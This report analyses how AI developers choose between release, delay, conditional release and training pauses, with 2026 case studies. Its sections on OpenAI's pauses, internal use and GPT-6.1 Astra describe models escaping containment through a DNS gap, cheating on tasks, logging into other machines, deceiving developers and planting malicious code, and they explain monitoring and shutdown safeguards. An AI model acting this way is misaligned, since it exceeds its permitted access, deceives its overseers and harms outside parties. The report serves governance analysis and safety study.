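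Levels 2 and 3 separate two kinds of API that people often treat as one. Level 1 is a useful reminder that a paper can help rivals or attackers even if the model is kept private. Brammer calls the scale "necessarily reductive" because it leaves out the timing of a release and any limits on distribution other than gating (making people apply or register before they download). Selected-first access through an API depends on both, so it has no level of its own.

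Both scales describe what a developer makes available, but not whether people can use it. In *Beyond Release*, Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues (2025) consider the resources and technical skill that people need to use a model, and how useful it is for their purposes, for example in their language. They calculated that running Meta's open-weight Llama 3.1 405B on one's own hardware took at least eight Nvidia H100 chips, which at about $25,000 each came to $200,000 before the cost of servers. Yet anyone could buy answers from the same model through an API at $5 per million tokens (fragments of words) of input and $16 per million of output.

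Publishing the weights may therefore be of little help to a poorly funded laboratory that wants to study them, but very helpful to someone who only wants the model's answers. An easy interface also widens access, including for criminals who couldn't have set up the model themselves. These questions help an analyst predict an option's consequences, but they don't generate options, and the hardware figures go out of date quickly.

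Toh and Jain propose sorting access by user and purpose. Models for learning would be open to everybody, models for research and development would require registration as they become more capable, and frontier models would go only to vetted organisations, whose access would be recorded and could be revoked. Regulators or a standards body would run the system. A regulator dealing with many models could choose this as a policy, but the proposal gives the developer of a frontier model few options to compare, because the developer's model would always fall in the top tier.

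### A strategy table

Each of the scales places options along only one or two dimensions, but a release has several. A strategy table gives each dimension its own column, and an option consists of one entry from each column. Ronald Howard's 1988 paper *Decision Analysis* recommended such tables for finding creative alternatives, and American wildlife agencies teach their staff to use them.

| When? | Who? | How? | Which abilities? |
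|---|---|---|---|
| Now | Staff | App | Full |
| After a fixed period | Researchers | API | Blocked by safeguards |
| After a condition is met | Vetted organisations | API with fine-tuning | Reduced in the weights |
| | Public | Downloadable weights | |

"Blocked by safeguards" means that the model still has its dangerous abilities, but refusals, filters and monitoring hinder their use. "Reduced in the weights" means that the developer has tried to remove or weaken those abilities. The table's four columns have three, four, four and three entries, which gives 144 combinations.

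A list of 144 options is too long to compare properly. In *Alternatives*, a workshop for wildlife managers, Thompson and Colvin (2025) teach that good alternatives serve the decider's values and are fully specified, internally coherent and distinct. The table ensures that every option is fully specified. Removing options that are incoherent or too similar to others shortens the list.

**Some combinations are incoherent and can be struck out.** Downloadable weights can't be combined with "blocked by safeguards", because the filters and monitoring stay on the developer's servers and the trained refusals, which come with the weights, are easy to remove. Toh and Jain cite an experiment that undid the safety training of Meta's Llama 2-Chat 70B for less than $200 of computing. This conflict between downloadable weights and safeguards rules out 12 combinations, one for each pairing of a date with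 a group of users. Downloadable weights can't be combined with "staff" either, because the developer already has the weights and would be releasing nothing. That rules out nine combinations, three of which are already gone, so the total falls by 18, to 126.

Some combinations should stay on the list even if they seem to conflict. For example, a developer could offer fine-tuning through a public API and still rely on safeguards, although researchers have used fine-tuning to strip safeguards from a hosted model. The combination is risky but possible, because the developer can detect such an attack and close the account.

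The remaining 126 combinations are sorted into groups. Two combinations belong in the same group if the difference between them is unlikely to change the decision. Applying the rules below from top to bottom places each combination in exactly one group.

| Option | Which combinations it covers | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Internal use only | Staff | 27 |
| Open weights | Outsiders can download the weights | 18 |
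| Structured access for researchers | Researchers, hosted | 27 |
| Selected-first access | Vetted organisations, hosted | 27 |
| Delayed release | Public, hosted, after a fixed period | 9 |
| Conditional release | Public, hosted, after a condition is met | 9 |
| Capability-limited variant | Public, hosted, now, abilities reduced in the weights | 3 |
| General hosted access | Public, hosted, now, other versions | 6 |

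Grouping the options takes some judgement. Downloads for approved applicants count as open weights here because copies can leak, but someone who trusted the applicants to keep the weights secret would put these downloads in a separate ninth group. A reduced version that the developer plans to publish next year counts as delayed release, although it could equally count as a capability-limited variant.

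The analyst then picks one fully specified combination to represent each group. If the people involved start to argue about a difference within a group, the analyst needs to split that group. For example, network defenders could receive the model with its full abilities or with its hacking abilities blocked, and a developer seriously considering selected-first access will probably want to compare the two.

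A table can only combine the entries in its columns. This one has no entry for "nobody", so the analyst has to add by hand the option of shelving the model and stopping even internal use. It also has no columns for price, the security of the weights or the countries in which the model is available. The analyst can look for such gaps by comparing the columns with the objectives. If an objective doesn't correspond to any column, a column may be missing.

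The analyst also cannot score the columns separately and add up the results. *Developing Alternatives* (2011), a training workbook from USGS and USFWS, gives an example about removing invasive species. Removing species A costs $15,000 and removing species B costs $7,000, but removing both costs $18,000 instead of $22,000. The entries for a model interact as well. Fine-tuning adds little danger when the users are a few known researchers, but much more when the users are the public.

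### What happens after the first step

A combination from the table describes one stage of a release, so a complete option must also cover what the developer will do next. Open Education Alberta's *Developing Management Alternatives*, a textbook on managing natural resources, says that alternatives are comparable only if they cover the same area, the same period and all the objectives. For instance, a plan to protect caribou by controlling wolves still has to specify how forestry will continue. Similarly, an option to give researchers access has to specify what the public gets in the meantime and for how long.

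A plan for selected-first access might read as follows. The details are invented.

- **Start:** 40 organisations that maintain widely used software get the model through an API.
- **Widen:** The public gets access once these organisations have repaired the serious flaws that the model found and outside testers have spent 30 days failing to get past the safeguards.
- **Hold:** If either condition is unmet, access stays as it is and the developer reviews the evidence every month.
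- **Withdraw:** If somebody uses an account for an attack, the developer closes it at once. It suspends the whole programme if it can't explain within two days how the attacker got in.

The rule for holding matters most when the evidence is inconclusive. A second plan might start with the same 40 organisations but open access to the public automatically after 90 days unless somebody shows that this would be dangerous. If the tests are inconclusive, the first plan keeps the model with the 40 organisations, while the second releases it to the public. Labelling both plans "selected-first access" would hide their different defaults, which can decide the outcome, as the go/no-go example showed.

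The developer can also learn from early steps, but only if it arranges to monitor the results. USGS's *Structured Decision Making* says that when people repeat a decision over time, early actions may improve later ones if a suitable monitoring programme is in place. The plan above needs somebody to count the repaired flaws and pay the testers. Otherwise the conditions for widening access will never be met, or someone will declare them met without evidence.

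### Which moves can a developer take back?

A plan to withdraw access is useful only if the developer can carry it out. Toh and Jain point out that a developer can limit requests to a hosted model, improve its safeguards or shut it down, but has no such control over a copy that somebody has downloaded.

| Move | Can the developer reverse it? | What remains afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| From staff to researchers or vetted organisations, hosted | Yes, by closing accounts | What users have learned and saved |
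| From selected users to the public, hosted | Yes, at a higher cost | The same on a larger scale, and customers who relied on the model |
| Loosening the safeguards on a hosted model | Yes | Answers given in the meantime |
| Publishing a paper on how the model works | No | The ideas |
| Letting approved applicants download the weights | Only for future downloads | Existing copies, which may spread |
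| Publishing the weights of a reduced version | No | All copies of that version; the full version stays under control |
| Publishing the full weights | No | All copies |

A developer that offers a model only through hosted access can publish the weights later, but it cannot then return to hosted access alone. It could still start a hosted service with better safeguards, but anyone could avoid them by using a downloaded copy.

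A developer can stop access to a model it hosts and restore it later. Anthropic suspended Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June 2026 and had permission to restore access within weeks. Meta lost that control over LLaMA, which it offered to approved researchers in 2023. Brammer recounts that the weights leaked online one week after Meta began taking requests, and rejecting later applicants would not have recovered the leaked copies.

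"Yes" in the table means only that reversal is technically possible. Once thousands of businesses have built products on a model, withdrawing it harms them and costs the developer revenue, so managers will look for reasons to put it off. It is easier to agree on conditions for withdrawal before the model has those customers. Delaying a release also does permanent harm, because a patient or network defender who needed the model in March isn't helped by getting it in September.

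A developer can release a model in stages even when each release is irreversible. OpenAI did this with GPT-2, an early language model. It published a version with 124 million parameters (the learned numbers) in February 2019, then larger versions until it reached 1.5 billion that November. OpenAI could not recall a version once people had downloaded it, but it held back the most capable one until the last stage, and researchers had nine months to study the smaller versions first.

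## Which options exist before and during training?

Most options in the strategy table assume the developer already has a finished model. Before that point, the question is often "Should we train it?", which leaves out at least five other courses of action.

### Between training as planned and not training

| Option | Main cost | What it makes possible later |
|---|---|---|
| Train as planned | The full bill and the full risk of training | The finished model, as early as possible |
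| Train a smaller model first | Some computing power and time | Changes to the larger run before it starts |
| Split the run at checkpoints | Time for tests at each one | Stopping early, or returning to a saved copy |
| Hold the run until containment is ready | Delay and engineering work | The same model, with less risk of escape during training |
| Change the training data | Work on the data, and some useful knowledge | A model that lacks some dangerous knowledge, whoever runs it |
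| Train for internal use only | Revenue from customers, plus monitoring | Research with the model, and perhaps a later release |
| Do not train | All the benefits of the model | Other uses of the money, or a later run with better methods |

A smaller run is useful only if the small model behaves like the large one, which is uncertain. In its September post on safety cases, OpenAI says they are hard to make rigorous because of "emergent complexity at each new level of AI capability". A good result from a small run is therefore a reason to start the larger run, but not to skip the larger run's tests.

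A developer can test a checkpoint, which is a copy of the weights saved partway through training, and stop the run if the test shows that the model will be too dangerous to use. Suppose a full run costs 60 and there is a 30% chance that the finished model will be too dangerous. A reliable test at the halfway point would save the remaining 30 in those cases, or 9 on average, so it would be worth buying at a cost of 4. If the test detects only half of the dangerous models, the average saving falls to 4.5, which is barely more than the test costs, but stopping those runs also prevents some of the harm that could occur in the second half of training.

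A developer can combine these options. It could hold its largest run, train smaller models in the meantime, and then split the large run at checkpoints.

### Early choices limit later ones

Some release options depend on decisions that the developer makes before or during training. If the developer removes material on biological weapons from the training data, publishing the weights later may be less dangerous. If it monitors the model throughout training, it will have records to use as evidence when it sets conditions for release. If it fails to secure the weights, a thief could publish them even if the developer had chosen not to.

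Fischhoff and colleagues made a similar argument about hazardous technologies in general. If people define a hazard only late in a technology's development, fewer options remain, and the money already spent creates pressure to finish the technology.

This can happen even when everybody reasons correctly. Suppose again that a run costs 60, and that the finished model would be worth 50 after subtracting its expected harm. Starting the run is worth −10, so the developer shouldn't start. If it starts anyway and spends 40, only 20 of the cost remains, so finishing is worth 30 even though starting was a mistake. Objections to a training run are therefore most likely to change the decision if they are raised before the run starts.

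The sunk-cost fallacy is a separate problem. Suppose a developer has spent 40 on a model when late tests lower the value of the finished model from 50 to 10. Finishing would cost another 20, so the developer should stop and accept the loss of 40. A manager who wants to justify the 40 already spent will be tempted to continue.

Once the model is finished, the training cost is the same under every option, including shelving the model, so it should not affect the comparison. An analyst who has already included revenue among the benefits would count it twice by also accepting the argument that the company must release the model "to earn back the investment."

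Developers sometimes hold back a model they have already paid for. Beaumont (2026), in *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*, reported that OpenAI had delayed GPT-6.1 Astra because it "didn't quite meet the bar". The model had become more persistent in completing tasks, but the company had to balance this against unauthorised behaviour. One delay doesn't show how often sunk costs lead developers to release a model anyway, because outsiders rarely learn when a company has released one despite similar doubts.

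### How OpenAI paused training in 2026

OpenAI stopped frontier training twice in 2026 and restarted it both times. The first pause followed the Hugging Face incident in July. In its August post on pacing, OpenAI says it immediately stopped running frontier models in its research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools that could reach the internet. It soon restored a more limited and secure way to execute code, then reviewed the remaining work case by case.

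On 7 August, OpenAI said it could not rule out that Astra had "Critical" cyber abilities. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that the company would slow the model's development until it had the right safeguards. On 18 August, OpenAI disclosed a two-week pause in reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for deployment. During the pause, staff strengthened the research environments and tested them with attacks. The largest planned run remained on hold while smaller runs produced evidence about the models' behaviour and the safeguards.

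OpenAI moved safety and alignment work into the more secure environments first, while a significant amount of other work on Astra remained paused. It also expanded its monitoring. If an alert suggested that a model had crossed a critical security boundary, staff had 30 minutes to establish that it was a false alarm. Otherwise they were expected to pause the activity. The monitoring used about 20% as much computing power as the model activity it covered, and OpenAI wrote that the security work had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research". On 1 September, OpenAI concluded in *Path to Astra* that the model did meet the Critical threshold.

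These measures did not prevent another escape. On 20 September, a research model that was supposed to be offline found a gap in the filtering of DNS, the system that translates website names into numerical addresses. It used the gap to contact an outside chatbot for help with a research question. According to TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026), the monitoring system raised an alert within 15 minutes and a person acknowledged it three minutes later. The automatic shutdown then failed, and the run continued for two and a half hours until someone stopped it by hand.

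On 25 September, OpenAI announced that it had paused training and evaluation of its most capable models. It also stopped running them with tools. The pause applied only to internal research, so ChatGPT and the public API kept running as normal, as the Chinese business newspaper 北京商报 (2026) reported in *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练*. Keeping these services running made the pause much cheaper than shutting down the whole company.

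Condon (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*, quoted OpenAI as saying it would resume training "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards". OpenAI also said it expected to pause again as AI developed. It decided not to resume the run in which the model had escaped and planned a new one with further alignment work, giving up at least some of what it had already spent on the old run.

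KSL's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access* reported on 23 October that the company had resumed reinforcement learning and internal use of its most advanced models. Several things had changed. In *Managing frontier AI risk*, OpenAI describes these safeguards:

- Frontier training has no live internet access, and a job stops automatically if monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet.
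- A central system can stop a job's model output within 35 seconds of an order to halt.
- OpenAI's strongest models continually look for ways out of the containment.
- A model needs a review before it moves from research to staff use, and another before release.

OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* (October 2026) reports that tests by the company's own models found serious weaknesses. The models escaped from hardened virtual machines (software-based computers meant to isolate a program), found new paths to the internet and communicated between tasks that were supposed to be separate.

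The two pauses show that a developer can pause a run without cancelling its programme, and that the length of a pause matters less than the test for ending it. The August work left a gap that a model found within about a month, and the automatic stop failed when it was needed, evidently because it had not been tested well enough. The October tests were more demanding, but almost all the evidence that they were demanding enough comes from OpenAI.

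Anthropic used a partial hold after its models escaped from test environments. According to 北京商报, it froze the configuration of some of its reinforcement learning environments, paused non-essential training and moved about 150 product engineers to safety and reliability work.

### Should safety research come before or after further gains?

A developer can hold a training run and use the time for safety research, or it can train a somewhat stronger model first and do the research later, perhaps with that model's help. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) gives a condition for choosing between the two.

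Gan models the period between an AI that fully automates software engineering and one that outperforms top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. At full speed, this period lasts 18 months. The catastrophe is an irreversible loss of human control over AI, and the hazard is the chance that it happens in a given month if it hasn't happened already. Part of the hazard comes from operating the current AI and continues for as long as that AI is in use. The rest comes from advancing to a stronger AI, so it stops during a pause.

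Three quantities determine whether a short pause reduces the total risk:

- A is the hazard still ahead, added up over the rest of the period.
- m is the proportion by which a month of safety research lowers all later hazard (strictly, a continuous rate).
- w is the monthly hazard of operating the current model during the pause.

The pause reduces risk if m × A is greater than w. In Gan's main scenario, A is 1.386 at the start, which corresponds to a 75% chance of catastrophe. With m at 0.086 and w at 0.002, a one-month pause for research removes about 0.119 of later hazard and adds 0.002 while the developer waits. Late in the period, the current model is more dangerous and less hazard is left to prevent, so from month 15.9 a pause at the usual level of safety research adds more risk than it removes. If the developer learns nothing from the research, m is 0 and waiting only adds risk.

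Even if an immediate pause would help, a later one might help more. Gan shows that waiting is better only if the extra protection from later research outweighs the protection lost in the meantime and any added danger from pausing with a stronger model in use, combined. Later research could offer more protection because stronger models may make safety research more productive and newer findings have less time to become outdated.

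The table shows the best time to start a 12-month pause in which the computing power for capability research goes to safety research. Without the pause, the chance of catastrophe is 75% in every row.

| Productivity of safety research by the end of the period | Share of early safety knowledge that remains useful | Best month to start | Risk if the pause starts at once | Risk if it starts in the best month |
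|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | All | 0 | 15% | 15% |
| Tripled | All | 0 | 15% | 15% |
| Unchanged | Half | 2.1 | 31% | 31% |
| Tripled | Half | 9.2 | 30% | 27% |

Waiting makes a noticeable difference only in the last row, where research becomes more productive and early knowledge also loses much of its value. Even there, pausing immediately achieves most of the reduction.

A limit on monthly hazard can change the best date to start a pause, because a pause can't undo a breach. Under the assumptions of the last row, with a limit of 0.15 a month, the pause must start between months 13.5 and 15.8. If it starts earlier, 12 months of research produces too little lasting protection for the final models. If it starts later, the developer has already exceeded the limit. At Gan's stricter main limit of about 0.05, no starting date works for this kind of pause.

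These results rest on the strong assumptions that the developer follows the rule, computing power doubles every six months regardless of the pause, development later resumes along the same path, and the danger ends when the period does. A fixed limit of 12 months' delay represents competition, so rivals don't react. The 75% risk is a judgement by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan chose the productivity of safety research, which nobody has measured, to match another of the group's judgements. The percentages therefore follow from these judgements and are not evidence that a real pause would reduce risk by 60 points.

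The comparison between m × A and w is still useful for a single training run. A developer can ask what its staff will learn during a hold, how much future danger that knowledge will prevent, and how dangerous the models in use will be in the meantime. OpenAI's September pause also reduced the danger from models in use, because the company stopped running its most capable models with tools.

### Internal use needs its own line

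A model can cause harm before anyone outside the company has access to it. TechSpot reports that one of OpenAI's internal models, while trying to cheat on a theorem-proving task, published a researcher's GitHub token (a digital key to an account) in a public repository. Anthropic reviewed more than 141,000 runs of cybersecurity tests and disclosed three escapes. According to 北京商报, a partner company had misconfigured the network isolation, and Anthropic's models reached real servers. A malicious software package also ended up on PyPI, a public library of Python code. Two of the affected companies noticed nothing unusual until Anthropic told them.

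Internal safeguards can also have gaps that a public launch would not reveal. Before August, OpenAI mainly monitored internal deployments and frontier reinforcement learning, and did not cover every research run in which models used tools.

After pausing internal use of its model for long-running tasks, OpenAI tried to measure whether better safeguards help by replaying some of the situations in which the model had misbehaved. The new monitoring caught considerably more of the misaligned actions, and the company judged the missed ones to be of low severity. In one of these, the model noticed that a resource was missing, logged into other machines without a good reason, and tried but failed to enter machines belonging to other employees. IT Brief New Zealand reported that OpenAI had seen no serious circumvention in the several weeks since limited internal use resumed. This is encouraging,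 but replaying known failures can't show how well the monitoring would catch new ones.

An analyst who lists "withhold" as a single option can't compare different kinds of internal use. The values below are invented and use the same scale as before.

| Internal use | Benefit | Expected harm | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| None: the model is shelved | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Limited: a few staff, restricted tools, full monitoring | 15 | 5 | 10 |
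| Broad: all staff, with access to company systems | 20 | 35 | −15 |

Moving from broad to limited use is worth 25, whether or not the developer later releases the model. Like the risk of theft, this gain does not affect a comparison of release options if it is the same under all of them.

The purpose of internal use also matters, because developers use their models to speed up AI research. A company can keep a model private and still use it to build a more dangerous successor. Gan examines a proposal by the AI Futures Project to make developers use older models for this research, for example with a nine-month lag. Gan simulates a longer lag, which uses up the full year of permitted delay, and finds effects ranging from a 36-point fall in the chance of catastrophe to a 12-point rise. The lag slows development most when models are already dangerous, so it can lengthen the riskiest period.

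## When is it better to wait, or to release only on conditions?

A developer can withhold a finished model and decide later whether to release it. People use "delay" for three such options, which end in different ways.

The developer might wait for a fixed time and then release the model regardless of what anyone has learned. Software security usually handles newly found flaws this way, as *The Oracle's Gambit* (Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026) describes. The software's maker gets 90 days to repair the flaw, with a possible 30-day extension, before the details become public. That wait is useful because the maker knows about the flaw and can work on it. If a developer keeps a model to itself for 90 days, network defenders have nothing new to work with, so they have no head start on attackers when the model comes out.

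The developer could instead wait for information, such as a test result, before deciding whether to release. It could also wait for work to be finished, as OpenAI did in August 2026 when it delayed parts of the release of GPT-6 Astra to strengthen and test its protections against hacking by users and unauthorised actions by the model.

A plan to "postpone the launch until March" could mean any of these. Colleagues may all agree to it, then discover in March that some expected a launch and others expected a decision on whether to launch.

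### What is it worth to keep the choice open?

Waiting gives up benefits, so it has to bring some gain in return. Quasi-option value is the gain from keeping a choice open so that it can be made with later information. Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher introduced the idea in their 1974 paper *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, which considers whether to build on a natural area that nobody could restore afterwards. Once the area is built on, new information about its value comes too late to change the decision. Arrow and Fisher showed that an irreversible step therefore needs a stronger justification than a reversible one, even for someone who doesn't mind risk. Claude Henry published a similar result the same year in *Investment Decisions Under Uncertainty*, finding that people who replace uncertain outcomes with their averages take irreversible steps too often.

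Under the earlier payoffs, general release of a model is worth 100 − 4,000p, where p is the chance of disaster. Suppose p is equally likely to be 0.5% or 5%, and the developer can't undo a release. A perfect test would reveal which value is right, but waiting for it would cut the benefits from 100 to 90.

| Option | Value if p is 0.5% | Value if p is 5% | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release now | 80 | −100 | −10 |
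| Never release | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Wait for the test, then choose | 70 | 0 | 35 |

The last row has a 0 because the developer would not release a model with a p of 5%. A developer who waited equally long but learned nothing would do best not to release, which is worth 0. All 35 therefore comes from learning, so the quasi-option value is 35.

Real tests make mistakes. Suppose the test is right 80% of the time, whether a model is safer or more dangerous. Out of 100 such models, 50 of each kind, 40 of the safer ones and 10 of the more dangerous ones pass. The developer releases those 50, gaining 70 on each safer model and losing 110 on each more dangerous one, for a net gain of 1,700, or 17 per model. Waiting is still the best option.

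Waiting can also be better than a release that already looks worthwhile. If the chance that p is 0.5% rises to 70%, releasing now is worth 26, so a go/no-go meeting would approve it. But waiting is worth 49 with the perfect test and about 33 with the test that is right 80% of the time.

The gain depends on how uncertain p is. In each row below, the two possible values of p are equally likely and average 2.75%, so releasing now is always worth −10.

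| Possible values of p | Release now | Wait for a perfect test |
|---|---|---|
| 2.75% for certain | −10 | 0 |
| 2% or 3.5% | −10 | 5 |
| 0.5% or 5% | −10 | 35 |
| 0% or 5.5% | −10 | 45 |

In *Pilot Early, Commit Late*, Tewari (2026) proves a similar result for businesses deciding whether to install AI systems now, run a trial or wait. If the future becomes more uncertain but no better or worse on average, waiting and running a trial become more valuable, while immediate deployment does not. Tewari is an investor writing about customers of AI companies, so only the logic applies to a developer's decision to release a model.

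We can also use the same payoffs to compare the different kinds of delay. We assume each delay is equally long and the developer could use the time to build safeguards that halve the expected harm.

| What the developer does during the wait | What happens afterwards | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Release on the agreed date | −20 |
| Runs the perfect test | Release only if p is 0.5% | 35 |
| Builds the safeguards | Release once they work | 35 |
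| Both | Release only if p was 0.5% before the safeguards | 40 |

Waiting for a fixed period without using it to test or build safeguards is worse than releasing at once. Testing and building safeguards happen to be equally valuable here, and doing both adds only 5 to the value of doing either alone, because they prevent much of the same harm. A team that can do only one should probably choose the one it is more confident of finishing.

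### When does waiting lose?

Waiting is pointless if the developer won't learn enough to change its decision. In the first example, a test has to be right more than about 61% of the time to have any value. Below that, releasing the model has a negative expected value even after a good result, so the developer would withhold it either way. Before postponing a launch for a test, a developer can ask what it would do after each result, and skip the test if the answer is always the same.

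Benefits may also shrink too fast for waiting to be worthwhile. In the more hopeful case, where releasing now is worth 26, if each month of waiting reduces the benefits by 10, the perfect test is worth waiting four months for, but not five. The test that is right 80% of the time is worth waiting two months for at most.

Developers' most common objection to waiting is that a rival might release first. Suppose p is again equally likely to be 0.5% or 5%, a rival might release an equally dangerous model during the wait, and a second release would then add no further harm. If the rival is certain to release, waiting prevents no harm and loses 10 in benefits, so it is worth −20, compared with −10 for releasing now. If the rival is certain not to release, waiting for the perfect test is worth 35, as before. At even odds, it is worth 7.5. Waiting is better than releasing now if the chance of the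 rival releasing is below about 82%, or 73% with the less accurate test.

So "somebody else will release it anyway" is a good argument only if it is very likely to be true. The assumptions behind these percentages also favour release, because two models are rarely perfect substitutes, a second one usually adds some harm, and one company's launch may speed up the other's.

A developer can also learn from a small trial. In Tewari's model, a trial is better than waiting exactly when the value of what the developer learns exceeds the trial's downsides, whereas an organisation that only waits builds no abilities of its own. But a trial reveals little about rare disasters. If a tenth of the danger falls within the trial, a model with a 5% chance of causing a disaster has only a 0.5% chance of causing it during the trial. A developer who thought it 50% likely that it had such a model would lower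 that probability only to 49.9% after a trial without a disaster. Attempted misuse and near misses are much more informative than the absence of a catastrophe, so a trial is worth running only if somebody is looking for them.

The value of waiting also depends on how much of a release the developer can reverse. If the developer can withdraw a hosted model before much harm occurs, releasing it rules out fewer later options, so there is less reason to wait.

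### What turns a promise into a condition?

A developer that says it will release a model "when it is safe" commits itself to very little. Tewari, drawing on a 2004 paper by Adner and Levinthal, notes that not every series of decisions contains a real option. The decider needs a credible right to choose later, a limit on what it can lose, and a later choice that could go either way. If a company has announced a launch date and promised the model to customers, its later choice can probably no longer go either way.

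A condition for release needs five parts. The examples are invented.

| Part | Too vague to use | Usable |
|---|---|---|
| A named test | "We will test for misuse" | Three outside teams each spend 200 hours trying to get past the hacking safeguards |
| A standard of evidence | "The results must be satisfactory" | No team finds a method that works for more than 2 of 100 harmful requests |
| An independent judge | The head of the product | A body that sees the full results and has no stake in the launch |
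| A date for review | "In due course" | 1 March, whether or not the tests are complete |
| A stated result of failure | "We will think again" | Only vetted defenders get the model, and the safeguards team has 60 days to repair it |

The date forces a decision about what to do next. It does not trigger a release, because that would turn the condition back into a fixed wait. Without a date, a hold can last indefinitely because nobody has to justify it.

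The value of waiting can depend heavily on the judge. In the example with the 80% test, waiting was worth 17. Suppose the test is just as accurate, but the judge is under pressure and lets half of the failed models through. Now 45 of the 50 safer models reach the public, and so do 30 of the 50 dangerous ones. The value falls to −1.5, so the developer would do better never to release.

Repeating a test can do similar damage. If the developer may test an unchanged model up to three times and release it after any pass, a dangerous model has a 49% chance of passing, compared with 20% for a single test, assuming the errors are independent. Even if the extra tests took no time, the value would drop from 17 to about 8. A developer that repairs the model between tests has a better reason to try again, but it may have repaired only what the test measures. The condition should therefore state how many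 attempts the developer may make and whether each new attempt needs a different test.

### Do the existing frameworks contain such conditions?

Landolt and colleagues describe the safety frameworks of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind as setting thresholds at which a model needs more safeguards or must stay private. Requiring safeguards to work before deployment makes release conditional, so the same paper's argument that developers' frameworks govern only whether to deploy a model or withhold it is too strong.

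Conditional release fits some companies' frameworks better than others. Ziosi and colleagues distinguish between developers that use thresholds as tripwires and those that use them as ladders. Their example of a tripwire is Meta's 2025 framework, in which crossing the threshold leads to "do not release" or "stop development" and safeguards are described only in general terms. The 2025 frameworks of Anthropic and OpenAI are ladders, in which each threshold triggers particular safety and security standards.

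Landolt and colleagues make a stronger case about timing. A safeguard standard does not settle how long defenders should have a model before everyone else, or who counts as a defender. Developers have made such choices anyway. Mozilla used Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to repair Firefox before the model's public release, and OpenAI planned to give a small group of testers first access to GPT-6 Astra's most advanced hacking abilities.

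| Framework | What sets off the rule | What has to follow | Who judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | The model reaches "High" or "Critical" ability | Sufficient safeguards before deployment, and at "Critical" during development too | Staff advise, leaders decide, a board committee oversees |
| Google DeepMind | The model crosses a capability threshold | More safeguards, or no deployment | The company |
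| Anthropic, since February 2026 | Dangerous abilities, combined with what rivals do | Stronger safeguards if rivals adopt them or Anthropic has a clear lead | The company |
| EU code of practice | The developer finds a systemic risk unacceptable | More safeguards and a new assessment, or a halt or recall | The developer first, with the European Commission able to step in |

A model reaches OpenAI's "Critical" level for hacking if, for example, it can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected systems without human help. OpenAI first tested GPT-6 Astra on a public benchmark, where it scored 100%. The company suspected that the model had seen some of the problems in training, so it built another test from 20 more recent flaws. Outside the benchmarks, experts watched the model take over a computer through a browser. This is good evidence that the model was dangerous,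 but the condition for release concerns whether the safeguards work, which is harder to show.

OpenAI also reports that Astra and similar models go through a "blocking alignment evaluation process" before internal use, so a failed test stops a model from moving forward inside the company.

**Standards of evidence.** OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra after concluding that its safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. Part of the evidence came from attempts to trick the model into helping with hacking. Astra refused 91.5% of the requests, compared with 59% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. That is a large improvement, but "sufficiently" doesn't specify a threshold, so an outsider can't tell whether 85% would have been enough. OpenAI's separate governance framework is more precise about severity. According to Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises*,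 it defines a systemic risk as foreseeable events that could cause more than 50 deaths or more than $1 billion in property damage in a single incident. A release standard would also need to specify what probability of such an event is acceptable.

Under the EU code, the developer has to add a safety margin for improvements in the model after the assessment, tests that fail to bring out its full abilities, and people who get around the safeguards. In the example, releasing after the wait is worthwhile if p is below 2.25%. If the measured value might be only half of the true p, the developer should require it to be below about 1.1%. Ziosi and colleagues find that companies often leave such margins out.

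They also point out that companies tend to judge each risk separately. Suppose a model has benefits of 90 and carries five dangers, each with an expected harm of 40. Each danger looks acceptable on its own, but the total harm is 200, so the developer should withhold the model.

The main weakness is that the developer usually judges its own evidence. Anthropic and Google DeepMind have used structured safety arguments for particular risks, but the company that wants to release the model also writes the argument. Ziosi and colleagues add that such arguments can't rule out unknown risks and may create a false sense of safety.

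GPT-6 Astra shows why a second opinion is useful. After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI built tests that tempted a model to attack the systems around it instead of solving a very hard task. GPT-5.6 Sol, running without its usual safeguards, attempted an attack in 56% of the tests that copied the original conditions. Astra never did, and OpenAI called it its most aligned model to date. Later in September, after the release, the UK's AI Security Institute published different results. *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call* (Jackson, 2026) reports that in the institute's simulations, Astra carried out unsanctioned attacks at a higher rate than earlier OpenAI models. It created fake identities to deceive developers and slipped malicious code into open-source projects. The model often seemed to know it was in a simulation, which makes the result harder to interpret, but it also attacked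 targets it had described as real.

Both sets of results could be accurate, because OpenAI had designed its test around the previous failure and the institute looked for other kinds. If the condition for release had named both tests and given the institute a say, OpenAI would at least have needed a better explanation for the release.

Under the EU code, a developer must assess the risk again after adding safeguards and explain in a report on the model why it is going ahead, which gives regulators something to check. The consequences of failure are less stable under the companies' own frameworks, because each company can rewrite its framework. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach 'Critical' Cyber Threshold* (2026) reported in August that OpenAI considered its safety rules outdated and was rewriting them, two weeks before it declared GPT-6 Astra ready for release. Updating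 old rules is sensible, but a developer that changes a rule while a model is waiting should also publish the model's result under the old version.

### GPT-6.1 Astra fails a test

In late September 2026, OpenAI cancelled the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. Gangwar (2026), in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*, relayed the Wall Street Journal's account. The company had expected a major improvement over GPT-6 Astra, especially on tasks done without human help. But in internal tests, the model disobeyed instructions, tried to deceive researchers and took actions its tasks did not call for. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it had scored poorly on alignment tests and was more prone to deception than earlier models.

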